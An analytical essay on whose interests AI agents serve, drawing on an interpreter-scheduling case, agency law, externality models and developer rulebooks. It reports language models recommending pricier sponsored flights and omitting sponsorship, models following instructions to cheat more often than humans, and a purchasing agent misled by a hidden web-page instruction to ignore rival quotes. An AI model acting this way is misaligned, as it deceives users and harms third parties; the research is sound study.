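# Who Commissions AI Agents and Whose Interests They Serve

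## Buyers, users and affected third parties

An employer, landlord or insurer usually chooses the AI system that sets a person's working hours, rent or insurance payment, and that person has no part in the purchase. Some of these systems are language-model agents, which plan and carry out tasks from written instructions. Many more are older programs that score applicants, set prices or fill schedules. Economists, lawyers and computer scientists have studied whose goals these systems serve and who is harmed when the systems achieve them.

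Yves Valerus interprets between Haitian Creole and English by phone and video for LanguageLine Solutions. In 2025 she would start a Thursday with a normal schedule and learn by the end of the shift that her Friday had become unpaid time off. Some days she came back from lunch to find no more work. LanguageLine had switched to scheduling software from NiCE, and the lost hours appeared under the pay code AEX, which LanguageLine describes as mandatory involuntary time off. According to her tax forms, reported in Huo (2026), *How algorithms wreaked havoc with these workers' schedules and cut their pay*, her income from the company fell 18% from 2024 to 2025. The average wage in *LanguageLine Interpreters Speak Out*, a survey by the Communications Workers of America, the union now organising there, is $20.19 an hour. At that wage, losing an eight-hour day costs an interpreter about $160.

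NiCE, the vendor, builds and sells the software. LanguageLine, the buyer, chose the product, pays for it and configures it. The users are whichever LanguageLine staff run the forecasts and schedules. Valerus is an affected third party, because the software's output determines her weekly schedule and she neither bought it nor gives it instructions. Hospital patients may also be affected if tighter staffing tires the interpreters. One former interpreter told Huo that the work had become draining enough to cause mistakes; the pause between calls had shrunk to 15 seconds.

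LanguageLine gives another cause for the cuts, saying that call volumes were lower than expected, partly because of new government policies. It also says it is adjusting the system to give staff steadier hours.

### What counts as an AI agent

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions with limited human supervision. Researchers differ on which software qualifies. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 widely used products, sets four conditions for inclusion rather than offering its own definition. A product must work with little oversight, break a high-level objective into steps, change things in the world rather than only converse, and handle new and loosely specified tasks.

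A shift scheduler does only one job, so it would fail the last condition. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) uses a broader definition that does include it: an artificial entity that acts on an objective function (a formal statement of what counts as success) to change its environment. The difference matters because most field studies of harm to third parties concern narrow software such as schedulers, while most of the controlled experiments use language models, and results from one do not necessarily apply to the other.

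Businesses are major buyers of the newer kind as well. Thirteen of the 30 products in the Index are enterprise workflow agents, which companies configure to automate their own tasks. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that about 93% of the deployed agents it surveyed serve human users rather than other software. Practitioners said that they often deploy agents inside the company first, and that even outward-facing systems tend to assist expert staff, who check the output. The person in control of these agents therefore usually works for the buyer.

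### Who can switch and who can complain

A person can buy an agent for personal use, and a company can buy one to serve its customers or to make decisions about people. The people involved have very different options for opting out in each case.

| Arrangement | Who can switch product | Who can complain | Who can often do neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user buys the agent, such as a personal shopping assistant | The user | The user, to the vendor | Outsiders the agent deals with, such as a restaurant whose tables a booking bot takes and resells |
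| A company buys it to serve users, such as an airline's chatbot | The company; the user can only change airline | The user, as the company's customer | Outsiders, such as a seller whose cheaper offer the agent passes over |
| A company buys it to decide about people, such as a shift scheduler | The company | The company, to the vendor | The people it decides about, unless the company, a contract or the law gives them a route |

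Paying for an agent does not guarantee control of it. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, use the term "shadow principals" for developers, platforms and advertisers who shape an agent's behaviour without the user's knowledge, which leaves the user unable to respond. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) warns that platform-controlled agents can become indispensable and lock their users in. It proposes agents that people run on their own devices and can move between services.

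When a company supplies an agent, the user can at least hold that company responsible. *The Agentic Economy* (2025) describes many existing products as "siloed service agents", new front ends to a single firm's goods and services. Air Canada had a chatbot of this sort, though it may not have been built on a language model. In 2022 the chatbot told a customer he could have a discount, which the airline then refused. He took the refusal to a civil tribunal, which rejected the airline's argument that it could not be liable for information from its agents.

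That customer knew he had lost something, but other users may not. Riedl and Desai describe a user who asks an agent for an item under $500. The agent gets her one for $450 and passes over the same item at $425, because the company that supplies the agent has a deal with the more expensive seller. She has what she asked for, so she has no reason to complain. The Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, a report by Sally Hubbard, raises the same worry about airline tickets.

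Valerus's position is weaker than either customer's. NiCE's customer is LanguageLine, so she cannot switch to another vendor. Her only way out was to quit, and LanguageLine's code of conduct barred interpreters from working for other translation services even as their hours fell. More than 200 interpreters signed a petition in 2025, and some have been trying to form a union since 2024. They can make these complaints as employees, but a rejected job applicant would have no employment relationship to rely on.

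Newer agents are not clearly easier to challenge. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, audited 63 public documents about agents, mostly research papers, for signs of features that would let someone question an agent's action. Records of what the agent did were clearly visible in 37 documents, a means of repairing the damage in 2, and a way to contest the action in 1. The sample is not representative, and companies may have complaint procedures that they do not publish, though outsiders can use only the procedures they can find.

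She also needs to know whom to complain to. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) gives the example of a misconfigured price-monitoring agent that sends millions of queries an hour to another firm's service and slows it for everyone. The firm sees the traffic but cannot tell whose account is behind it. By default, most products in the Index do not even disclose to users or third parties that they are AI.

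### Principal, agent and third party in law

For centuries, law has dealt with people acting for others. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) quotes a description of agency as an "ancient device for getting business done." One person, the principal, asks another, the agent, to act on her behalf and under her control, and the agent agrees. The agent must stay within his authority, which covers what he can reasonably infer as well as what the principal spelled out. For example, an assistant told to get an urgent document to another city by nine the next morning may choose the courier. The agent also owes the principal loyalty, so if she sends him to buy 100 widgets for $10,000 and he finds them for $9,000, he may not keep the difference.

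In agency law, the third party is the person with whom the agent deals, such as the seller of the widgets. The law protects her because principals could otherwise keep the profitable contracts and disown the rest, and trade through agents would collapse. An agent who conceals that he acts for someone else is therefore liable for the contract himself. For wrongs outside contract, *How to Count AIs* (2026) cites the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a standard summary of American agency law. Under the Restatement, a human agent is personally liable for his own wrongful acts, even when he commits them on the job. The principal is also liable to the injured party if she authorised or later approved the conduct. A human dispatcher who receives an unlawful order thus has a personal reason to refuse it, which software lacks because it has no money to lose and cannot be imprisoned.

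Riedl and Desai, a computer scientist and a business-law scholar, argue that computer science has theorised only part of this problem. The field usually considers only the agent and the programmer or user who supplies the objective. It has much to offer on incomplete instructions, which raise similar problems in law and computing, but little on loyalty, meaning whether the agent favours the company that deployed it over the person using it, or on third parties, who may not know for whom the agent acts. Developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but a model could meet all three standards, as developers now apply them, and still favour the deploying company over the user and leave third parties unaware of whom it represents.

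*When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 58 studies, describes current assistants whose memory, permissions and authority revolve around one user. Standard chat formats have a single slot for human input. Other people are still involved, either because the user shares information about them or because of what the assistant does. The review included only studies that described some risk to these people or to the user, so the number of studies doesn't show how common such problems are.

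In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) are fairly relaxed about the gap in online shopping, because card checks and the interfaces through which shops accept orders already establish who is paying, and card issuers can reverse a bad purchase. That seems right for shopping, but a worker whose shift disappears has no equivalent of a card issuer to turn to.

Agency law also does little for Valerus, although it is concerned with third parties. Its rules about disclosure in contracts hardly address her problem, because she is not deciding whether to do business with an agent. A duty of loyalty would not help her either, because a perfectly loyal scheduler would serve LanguageLine's interests. For this reason, some proposals would extend an agent's duties beyond its principal.

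### The question and its tests

*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes between direct and social alignment. A system has direct alignment when it pursues its operator's goals, whatever happens to anyone else. It has social alignment when it also takes account of everybody it affects. Most public worry about AI agents concerns failures of direct alignment, where an agent does something its owner did not want. But a directly aligned system can also do harm. In one of the paper's examples, a developer builds a recommendation model to maximise engagement on a social network, learns that it is sharply increasing political polarisation, and changes nothing. The model does what the developer built it to do, but it harms people who had no part in the decision, which economists call an externality.

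*Owner-Harm* (2026) defines the opposite case formally, and the definition is useful for contrast. An agent harms its owner when its actions help to move the world from a state s₀ to a state s′ that is worse for the owner:

U_O(s′) < U_O(s₀)

where U_O is the owner's utility, a number for how well a state suits the owner. In the cases that matter here the owner gains, or at least does not lose, and the utility of some third party T goes down. The baseline has to change too. Comparing T's position before and after would blame the software for a recession. The better comparison is with what would have happened if a person in the same post, with the same orders, had made the decision:

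U_T(s_agent) < U_T(s_human)

It is undisputed that an agent reflects its buyer's goals, and nobody would buy one that didn't. People disagree about whether it does so at third parties' expense, whether it does so systematically, and whether it does so more than a human in the same job would. Any of these could be true without the others.

Evidence that a system serves its buyer at others' expense would be a loss that comparable people escape where the buyer has no such system, preferably alongside a gain to the buyer from the same decisions. Valerus's 18% is not conclusive, because demand fell in the same year. The pattern of the cuts is more suggestive. Interpreters told Huo that LanguageLine had reduced hours before, but that schedules became fragmented only in 2025, with, for example, seven hours off followed by an hour and a half of work in the evening. Daniel Schneider, a Harvard researcher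 on hourly work, calls this a "risk shift", in which the cost of uncertain demand moves from the firm to its workers. Huo notes that few case studies have documented such tools reducing wages. Evidence against the claim would be losses that occur with or without the software, or third parties who do better under it. The Shift Project (2025), a research group that Schneider helps lead, cites interviews indicating that employers use scheduling software to comply with fair-workweek laws, which set minimum standards for notice and hours, although turning those laws into code has proved difficult.

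"Systematically" rules out ordinary errors, such as the Air Canada chatbot's mistake in the customer's favour or a shopping agent's purchase of a dozen eggs for $31, which cost its own user money. A systematic effect would favour the buyer, recur across different buyers and products, and change when the buyer changes the instructions. Scattered errors would be evidence against such an effect, as would, in part, harm that depends more on the firm than on the software. There is some sign that the firm matters in this way. A Cornell professor who has studied unionised call centres told Huo that unions tend to bargain over scheduling and shield workers from the fallout. Carlos Aramayo, who leads a hospitality workers' union, told the US Senate that such outcomes are "management decisions" and not preordained by the software. If he is right, the outcomes depend mostly on the buyer's choices, and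 another owner could use the same product and treat people quite differently.

Field cases seldom allow a direct comparison between an AI agent and a human in the same role. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison in the laboratory. Participants earned more for reporting higher die rolls, and wrote instructions for a person or a language model to report on their behalf. In another version, they could hide earnings from a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross, so cheating cost a third party money. Human agents followed roughly 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, although they earned more by obeying. The models followed about 60% in the tax task and 95% in the dice task.

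This is the most direct support for "more than a human would", but it has limits. The models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) date from 2023 and 2024. An explicit prohibition at the end of the instructions cut compliance sharply, though a buyer who wants the cheating has no reason to add one. The larger limit is that cheating differs from most of the decisions buyers delegate. Cancelling a shift at short notice is lawful in many places, and a human scheduler might do it as readily as a program. If human schedulers with LanguageLine's targets made the same cuts, this part of the claim would be false for that company.

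People occasionally resist what an automated system recommends. Amazon warehouse managers ignored recommendations from the company's staffing software and asked their superiors to switch its controls off, according to BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem*, which draws on reporting by Business Insider. They complained that the system missed context and pulled workers away from areas that needed more staff. The managers were protecting the flow of work, which may or may not have benefited the workers.

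## How a purchase sets an agent's objective

People at the buyer and the vendor make most of the choices behind a warehouse staffing recommendation before a manager can overrule it. They decide what problem the software should solve, how to measure success and how much risk of harm to accept. The buyer's interests enter the system through these choices, even if nobody involved wishes the workers ill.

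### From the buyer's problem to the renewal

Suppose a call centre supplies interpreters to hospitals by phone, and its operations director notices that she is paying people to wait between calls. She tells her colleagues that the company has too many paid hours. An interpreter looking at the same records might have said that calls arrive in bursts and that nobody knows next week's schedule, which would point to buying a different product. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) counts this early step of defining the problem among the places where a system's goals can go wrong, because the task that developers set is only a proxy for a problem in the world.

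Procurement, finance and IT staff then write a tender or hear the vendors' sales pitches, with no interpreter taking part. An interpreter could have asked for two weeks' notice of any change, or for a limit on split shifts, and the vendors would have had to include that in their bids. After signing, the buyer must pay to change the finished product to meet the same request.

The buyer and the vendor also agree to measure success by labour cost per call and the share of calls answered within 30 seconds, because payroll and the phone system already record these figures. Neither system records the mistakes a tired interpreter makes, which a hospital or an interpreter could have proposed tracking as well. LaCroix observes that developers often build objectives around whatever is easy to measure, and that a system cannot distinguish the measure from the goal behind it.

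Next, the vendor's engineers fit a forecasting model to past schedules. Those records may show that interpreters accepted most late changes, but not that they were afraid to refuse. If so, the model will treat late changes as no burden to interpreters. An interpreter could have told the engineers about this fear. LaCroix's own example is predictive policing, where software directs patrols to places where it predicts crime. It is trained on arrests, which reflect where police have been more than where crime occurs. Extra patrols then produce extra arrests, and the next model sends still more patrols. The residents affected by the error have the least access to anyone who could correct it.

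The buyer's scheduling manager, perhaps with a consultant from the vendor, then sets how high the forecast probability of a quiet evening must be before the software cancels shifts. In a language-model agent, an instruction in the system prompt, such as one to keep staffing within budget, could serve the same purpose. An interpreter could have asked for a higher threshold, or for an added instruction to look for volunteers first. Such changes take little effort, but people outside the company can hardly ask for them if they don't know the settings exist.

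How the vendor is paid also matters, and only the buyer and the vendor negotiate it. A vendor paid a flat licence fee earns the same whether the software cancels ten shifts or a hundred. A vendor paid a share of the savings, as some suppliers to health insurers are, earns more with every cancellation. If a union had taken part in the negotiation, it could have asked for part of the fee to depend on staff turnover.

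After a year or two, finance staff compare the savings with the fee and decide whether to renew. If the software has left calls unanswered, the buyer has lost money and will press the vendor to fix it. If it has only made the interpreters' lives harder, neither company has much reason to pay for a fix, and the interpreters who quit are no longer there to explain why they left. Over several contracts, this could shift a product towards the buyer's interests without anyone planning it.

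LaCroix divides the people around a system into "shareholders", his broad term for those who build, deploy, use or profit from it, and "stakeholders", those it affects. He expects the most serious misalignment where the two groups are distinct, and concludes that alignment is more a matter of governance than of engineering. His argument is conceptual, and he does not estimate how many purchases leave out the people affected. Some purchases cannot include them directly. A company buying hiring software, for example, cannot consult people who have not yet applied, though it could consult someone who represents them.

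### The cut-offs and the band between them

To illustrate the threshold step, suppose that cancelling an evening's shifts gains the call centre an amount g. With probability p, a hospital then fails to reach an interpreter in time and a patient suffers a loss h. The call centre bears only a share s of that loss, through appeals, fines or lost business. For example, s is 0.2 if one harmed patient in five wins full compensation and the call centre bears no other loss.

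The call centre comes out ahead whenever g is larger than its own expected cost, p·s·h. Its agent therefore cancels the shifts when

p < g/(s·h)

An agent that counted the patient's whole loss would cancel them only when

p < g/h

With g = $1,000, h = $10,000 and s = 0.2, the cut-offs for p are 0.5 and 0.1. Below 0.1 both agents cancel, and above 0.5 neither does. Between 0.1 and 0.5 only the buyer's agent cancels, even though the expected harm is greater than the gain. At p = 0.3, for example, the call centre gains $1,000 and expects to pay $600 in compensation, so it is $400 better off. Patients expect to lose $3,000 and recover $600, so they are $2,400 worse off. The combined expected loss is $2,000.

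| Share of the loss the buyer bears (s) | The buyer's agent acts when p is below | Width of the harmful band |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 1.0 | 0.1 | none |

If s falls below 0.1, the agent cancels even when harm is certain. This result doesn't require anyone to program the formula, because a scheduling manager who adjusts the threshold until the company's costs stop falling will reach about the same threshold. A designer could instead add the missing share to the objective as a weight on third parties' losses.

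More accurate forecasts can help patients even if s stays the same. Suppose a selfish agent estimates a 0.3 chance of harm on each of 100 evenings. It cancels shifts on all of them, and about 30 patients suffer. A better model separates these into 50 evenings with a 0.05 chance and 50 with a 0.55 chance. The agent now cancels only on the 50 lower-risk evenings, and two or three patients suffer. But if the better model had split the evenings into chances of 0.2 and 0.4, both groups would still fall inside the band, and the agent would still cancel on all 100.

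So far the $1,000 has counted as a gain to society as well as to the call centre, which is right only if it is a real saving. Suppose it consists entirely of wages, and the interpreters can do nothing useful with an evening cancelled at an hour's notice. They are then $1,000 poorer and the company is $1,000 richer. Society saves nothing, so an agent that counted everyone would not cancel if doing so put patients at any risk. With two weeks' notice, the interpreters might find other work or another use for the evening, worth $600 to them. The real saving would then be $600, and the cut-off for an agent that counts everyone would be 0.06. Short notice therefore turns savings into transfers from the interpreters to the company, as do rules like LanguageLine's ban on working for other translation services.

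A buyer can even profit from a technology that makes the economy less productive. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) describes workers who earn more than they could elsewhere because a successful product depends on their knowledge. Managers have a reason to make such workers replaceable. If automation cuts their pay by $1,000 and output by $300, the owners still gain $700. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms do aim automation at such tasks, which lowers workers' earnings. A buyer's report of $700 saved would look the same whether the saving came from lower pay or from a real improvement.

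### Objectives as incomplete contracts

In the call centre example, nobody mentioned patients when setting the objective. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that omissions like this are routine and compare an AI system's objective to a contract with a human worker. A complete contract would state the worker's reward for every action in every circumstance. People can rarely write one, because they fail to foresee some circumstances, cannot afford to draft terms for others, and cannot describe others precisely enough for a court to check. Even an order for 100 pounds of peas to be delivered next Tuesday omits what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. Designers face much the same limits when they write an AI system's objective.

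Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow an example about a robot whose reward depends only on moving boxes across a room. A vase appears in its path, and the robot knocks it over. A woman paid by the box would walk around the vase, even though her contract doesn't mention vases either. She expects to pay for the damage, lose her job or feel ashamed, so law and custom fill the gap in her contract.

This bears on whether software treats third parties worse than a person in the same job would. A human scheduler given the same cost target as a program may still hesitate before cancelling a colleague's shift for the third time in a week, and her discomfort works like an increase in s. But the comparison dates from 2018, and the robot in it has no information except its reward. Current language models are trained on human writing and may fill some gaps in their objective as a person would. It remains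 unclear whose interests they favor when the buyer's conflict with a third party's.

Gaps do more damage when one part of a job is much easier to measure than the rest. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite an example from earlier economic work, in which a repair shop pays mechanics for each completed repair. The shop can count repairs but cannot easily check a diagnosis, so the mechanics talk customers into repairs they don't need. The economists advise weakening the reward for the measurable part, such as by paying teachers a fixed salary instead of a bonus for test scores. For a scheduler, this would mean asking for smaller savings than the software could deliver. A buyer has little reason to do that unless neglecting the rest of the job also costs the buyer money.

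They also suggest giving a system information about everything its owner cares about, which they compare to selling the firm to the agent. A photo-tagging system could then earn reward for avoiding bad publicity as well as for correct tags. This would fix the omissions that the buyer regrets, but it would not close the band in the worked example, because an agent that perfectly understood the call centre's interests would still count only a fifth of a patient's loss.

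### What vendors choose to build

Buyers choose among the products on sale, and earlier buyers' preferences have influenced which products get built. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that if buyers prefer software that replaces workers, developers have a strong incentive to build that software first. They contrast it with "pro-worker" AI, which makes human skills more valuable by extending what workers can do.

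They give several reasons why the preference might persist. The leading AI firms have built their expertise and sales around automation for large companies, and start-ups that use those firms' platforms tend to follow. Managers on bad terms with a union may avoid any tool that makes workers more essential, even if it would raise output. AI-based surveillance can also lead firms to share less with their staff, because managers who can enforce compliance have less need to encourage it with good pay. In earlier work from 2023, Acemoglu and Johnson add an ideological reason, that much of the field sees machines that surpass people at everything as its highest goal.

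The evidence that the market as a whole leans this way is thin. Acemoglu and colleagues describe their reading as informal and say that no authoritative estimates exist. They also accept that the market may correct itself, since a tool that makes workers more productive should make money for its buyer. One of their examples suggests it can. In 2024 a Chinese delivery platform added a chatbot that converts speech to text and back for couriers with hearing impairments, who had been getting more bad reviews than other couriers because the job involves phoning customers. The gap in reviews closed, which benefited both the couriers and the platform.

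The economist Gans makes the more basic complaint, in *wtf is pro worker ai*, that the paper by Acemoglu and colleagues leaves him unsure what pro-worker AI is. He has a point, because they say the same patent-search tool could be pro-worker or merely labour-saving, depending on whether examiners use it to make deeper comparisons or only faster ones. That makes it hard to measure how much pro-worker AI the market fails to supply. The narrower claim that vendors respond to the people who pay them doesn't depend on the definition.

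It also suggests that a different payer could get different products. Government insurance programmes paid for 43% of the $4.9 trillion spent on US health care in 2023. A 2009 federal law used payments and penalties to promote electronic health records, and the share of hospitals with them rose from about 10% to nearly all in less than a decade. Acemoglu and colleagues would like public money to steer AI in the same way. A large payer can evidently change what hospitals adopt, but a public agency that mainly wants to spend less has its own problem to solve, and may leave out patients and staff just as a company would.

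### What can raise the buyer's share

A defender of the market could accept all of this and reply that s is often close to 1, because companies have reputations, they compete for staff and tenants, and people can sue them. Some economists now add that AI agents will let the affected side bargain for itself.

Reputation works best when the harm is public and the company's name is attached to it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that when Google's image software labelled Black people as gorillas, Google probably suffered with advertisers, investors, users and its own employees, because the error offended values widely shared among these groups. Google therefore had to care about people its objective had left out. A rejected job applicant may never learn that software turned her down, and the employer's customers are even less likely to hear of it.

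Competition for staff raises s when workers can leave easily and can tell in advance which employer is better. A call centre with erratic schedules would then have to pay more to recruit. The same goes for landlords if tenants can afford to move. But many people have few alternatives. Acemoglu and colleagues note that couriers with hearing impairments worked longer hours than others on the platform despite their worse results, which suggests they had little choice. And if every call centre in town buys a similar scheduler, workers gain little by switching employers.

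Competition for customers can work in the opposite direction. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models firms that replace workers with AI. Displaced workers spend less, which reduces sales for every firm in the sector, but a firm that automates bears only its own share of that loss. With N equal firms, the share is 1/N, which plays the same role as s. In the paper's example, AI does a task for 30% of the wage, so the firm saves 70%. The displaced worker recovers 30% of her lost income and would have spent half of the rest in the sector, so the sector loses sales worth 35% of the wage. If there are ten firms, the one that automated loses sales worth only 3.5% of the wage.

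When there are many firms, they automate at twice the rate that would maximise their combined profits. Each would do so even with perfect foresight, because automating is profitable whatever the others do. A monopolist would bear the whole loss itself, so it would stop where profits were highest. Here each firm ignores the loss it causes its rivals. That harm is different from a cancelled shift, but it shows that more competition does not always make a buyer's interests count more. The result is theoretical, and the excess automation would disappear if displaced workers quickly found equally good jobs.

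Liability raises s directly if someone detects the harm and can trace it. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, illustrate this with invented figures for India's data-protection law. A firm complies if compliance costs less than ρ(F + L), where F is the fine, L is the damage to its reputation, and ρ is the probability that a breach occurs and the regulator catches and punishes it. With a fine of 2.5 billion rupees, reputational damage of 1 billion and a ρ of 0.15, breaking the rules costs 525 million on average. Complying costs 100 million, so the firm complies, as it would for any ρ above about 3%. They conclude that, with fines that large, the regulator's ability to detect breaches matters more than the size of the fine.

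If a court orders the call centre to pay the patient's full $10,000 loss but only 15% of cases reach a judgment, s is 0.15 and the agent's cut-off rises to 0.67. To make the call centre count the whole loss, the court would have to award about $67,000 in each case that does. A regulator could instead charge in advance for the expected harm of each cancellation, but it would have to know p and h. Andrei and Garlappi (2025), in *The Quiet Hand of Regulation*, say the weakness of such charges is that they require precise knowledge of the harm when people are uncertain or disagree about the cost.

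Tracing harm to its source may be harder with AI agents than with clerks. Darapaneni and colleagues imagine a purchasing agent that reads a vendor's web page containing a hidden instruction to ignore a rival's quotes. The agent overpays by 20% on forty orders before the monthly review, whereas a clerk who misread the page would have placed one bad order. The vendor's page, the model, the agent's spending authority and the slow review all contributed, so nobody can apportion the blame without a record of each step. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) makes a related point about buyers who spread this work among several companies. Comparing the costs of in-house and outsourced work does not settle who will defend the result when one company runs the system, another coordinates it and a third relies on its output.

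The remaining argument comes from the economist Ronald Coase, who held in 1960 that if bargaining were cheap enough, the parties to an externality could settle it between themselves. On the evening with a 0.3 chance of harm, cancelling the shifts is worth $400 to the call centre and costs patients $2,400 after compensation. A hospital acting for its patients could pay the call centre any sum between those figures to keep the interpreters on, and both sides would be better off. If the hospital instead had a contractual right to a staffed line, the call centre would have to buy permission to cancel. It would offer at most $1,000 for something the hospital values at $3,000, so the interpreters would stay on in this case too, and the hospital would not have to pay to keep them.

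The bargain fails if arranging it costs more than the $2,000 it saves. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, point out that AI agents could learn prices, negotiate, write contracts and check compliance very cheaply. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, envisages agents that faithfully represent people in negotiations. Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, makes the fullest case in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. In one of his examples, the agent of a family with an asthmatic child quotes a price to a diesel truck that wants to use their street, and the truck's agent pays or takes another route. In another, the agents of 10,000 residents instantly form a coalition and name a joint price for a factory's extra pollution. Such agents would help affected third parties, who are often numerous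 and unorganised and each stand to lose too little to hire a lawyer.

Krier acknowledges that the scheme needs somebody to decide who holds the right at the start, and that this choice affects who ends up richer. If an employer may lawfully cancel a shift at an hour's notice, the interpreter's agent, not the employer's, would have to offer money. Wealth matters too, since a poor farmer may sell a factory the right to pollute just because he needs cash. Krier suggests publicly funded agents, modeled on public defenders, for people who cannot afford one, and he relies on courts to enforce the deals.

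The agent must also be loyal to the person it represents. An interpreter who borrowed an agent from her employer would run the risk that it favoured the employer, just as the shopper's agent favoured a partner seller. Shahidi and colleagues call agents lent by a platform "bowling-shoe" agents. They also warn that cheap agents can harm others, for example when applicants flood employers with tailored applications and make good candidates harder to find.

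Even free and loyal agents cannot prevent some harms. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that giving every worker an AI agent to bargain with her employer would reduce excessive automation but not end it, because much of the loss falls on other firms outside the negotiation. An agreement among the firms would not hold, since each would gain by breaking it and none could observe how much the others had automated. In their model, only a tax on automation fully corrects the problem.

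There is little experimental evidence on this so far. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) introduces a test of whether self-interested language-model agents can cooperate through contracts, and describes agents that negotiate and carry out their own terms as largely unexplored. Even when bargaining takes little effort, an agent needs someone to bargain with. A scheduler that cancels an interpreter's shift makes no offer, so the interpreter's agent could bargain only if the employer, a contract or the law required someone to negotiate.

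## Whose side language models take when interests conflict

Before any buyer writes a system prompt, the company that trained the language model has decided whose instructions the model should put first. Anthropic and OpenAI publish their rules on this. Researchers have since tested what models do when one answer would profit the company deploying them and another would be better for someone else. Most of the tests involve sponsored products, because the loss is easy to measure when, for example, a traveller pays $1,300 for a flight and a similar one costs $600.

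### The developers' written rules

*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training, describes the values the company wants its Claude models to have. The January 2026 version names three kinds of principal: Anthropic, the "operators" who build products on Claude, and the users who talk to it. Anthropic generally wants Claude to trust them in that order, though not rigidly. Claude should treat an operator much as an employee treats a manager, and follow reasonable instructions even when they come without an explanation. An operator may restrict what Claude does for users but may not turn it against them, for example by having it deceive them in ways that harm them.

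Anthropic also asks Claude to consider people who are not its principals. In a negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing its interests. For conflicts between an operator's wishes and the wellbeing of outsiders, Anthropic compares Claude to a contractor who builds what the client wants but won't break the safety codes that protect other people. Such codes mainly address serious harm, so Claude might not treat cancelling an interpreter's shift at short notice as a breach.

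OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, sets out a "chain of command" in which OpenAI's rules come first, then instructions from the "developer" (the company building a product on the model), and then the user's. Text that the model reads while working, such as an email or a web page, has no authority by default. An outsider who writes to the agent can therefore give it information but not instructions. Her main protection is OpenAI's general limits on harming people.

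Both companies' rules mostly rank whose instructions the model should follow, which is separate from whose welfare it should consider. A tenant's or job applicant's interests may count under the rules even if she has no way to tell the model how a decision would affect her. The rules also depend on training that does not always work. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always behave as its constitution describes, and that some of the company's specialised models do not fully fit the document.

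### Booking a flight through a sponsored assistant

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 language models from seven families as booking assistants for a travel company that earns extra commission from certain airlines. The system prompt named these sponsors, which varied at random between trials, and encouraged the model to favour their flights without requiring it to. A traveller asked for a flight on a fixed route and date, and the model had two options, of which the sponsored one cost about twice as much. Details in the request, such as the traveller's occupation, suggested that she was either well off or poor. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and traveller's status.

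Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive sponsored flight more than half the time. On average, the models recommended it to richer travellers in 64.1% of trials and to poorer ones in 48.6%. The gap ranged from 2 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 to 62 for DeepSeek-R1. It widened when models reasoned before answering. The rate for richer travellers rose by 17.5 points, while the 9-point fall for poorer travellers was within the margin of error. Larger models treated travellers better in the Claude and Gemini families, and slightly better in the GPT family, but favoured the sponsor more in the other four families.

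One explanation for the gap is that the models do weigh the traveller's loss, since an extra $700 matters less to someone rich. Wu and colleagues examined this by stating the traveller's wealth, from $400 to $200,000, and the commission, at 1%, 10% or 20%. They then modelled the probability that a language model recommends the sponsored flight as

P = σ(α + β(c_n − c_s)/w + γ·r·c_s)

Here c_s is the sponsored fare, c_n the ordinary fare, w the traveller's wealth and r the commission rate. The function σ converts any number into a probability. A high α means the model favours the sponsored fare regardless of the extra cost or the company's earnings. A high β means it favours that fare less when the extra cost is large relative to the traveller's wealth, and a high γ means it responds to how much the company would earn.

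Almost all the models had a moderate to high α. Most also responded to the traveller's wealth, but a larger commission did not reliably lead to more recommendations. Wu and colleagues caution that models already recommending the sponsor nearly every time could hardly recommend it more often when the commission rose. Unlike the selfish agent in the call-centre example, which weighs the buyer's gain against the buyer's share of the harm, the models mostly followed the hint in the system prompt and then made some allowance for the traveller's wealth.

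Even when the traveller had enough money only for the cheaper flight, models recommended the more expensive one 21.4% of the time. When she could afford neither, they recommended it 31.5% of the time, perhaps because she was no more likely to buy one than the other.

In a second experiment, the traveller asked to book with a particular airline that was not a sponsor. Every model sometimes brought up a sponsored flight anyway, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so every time. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about fares, flight times or stopovers. Omissions were more common. Models that raised a sponsored flight left out the price in 21% of cases on average, and the fact of sponsorship in 65%. The models that favoured the sponsor least in the first experiment were not the most open about sponsorship in the second:

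| Model | Recommended the dearer sponsored flight | Left out the sponsorship when raising a sponsored flight |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 37% |
| Qwen3 Next | 70% | 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% | 98% |

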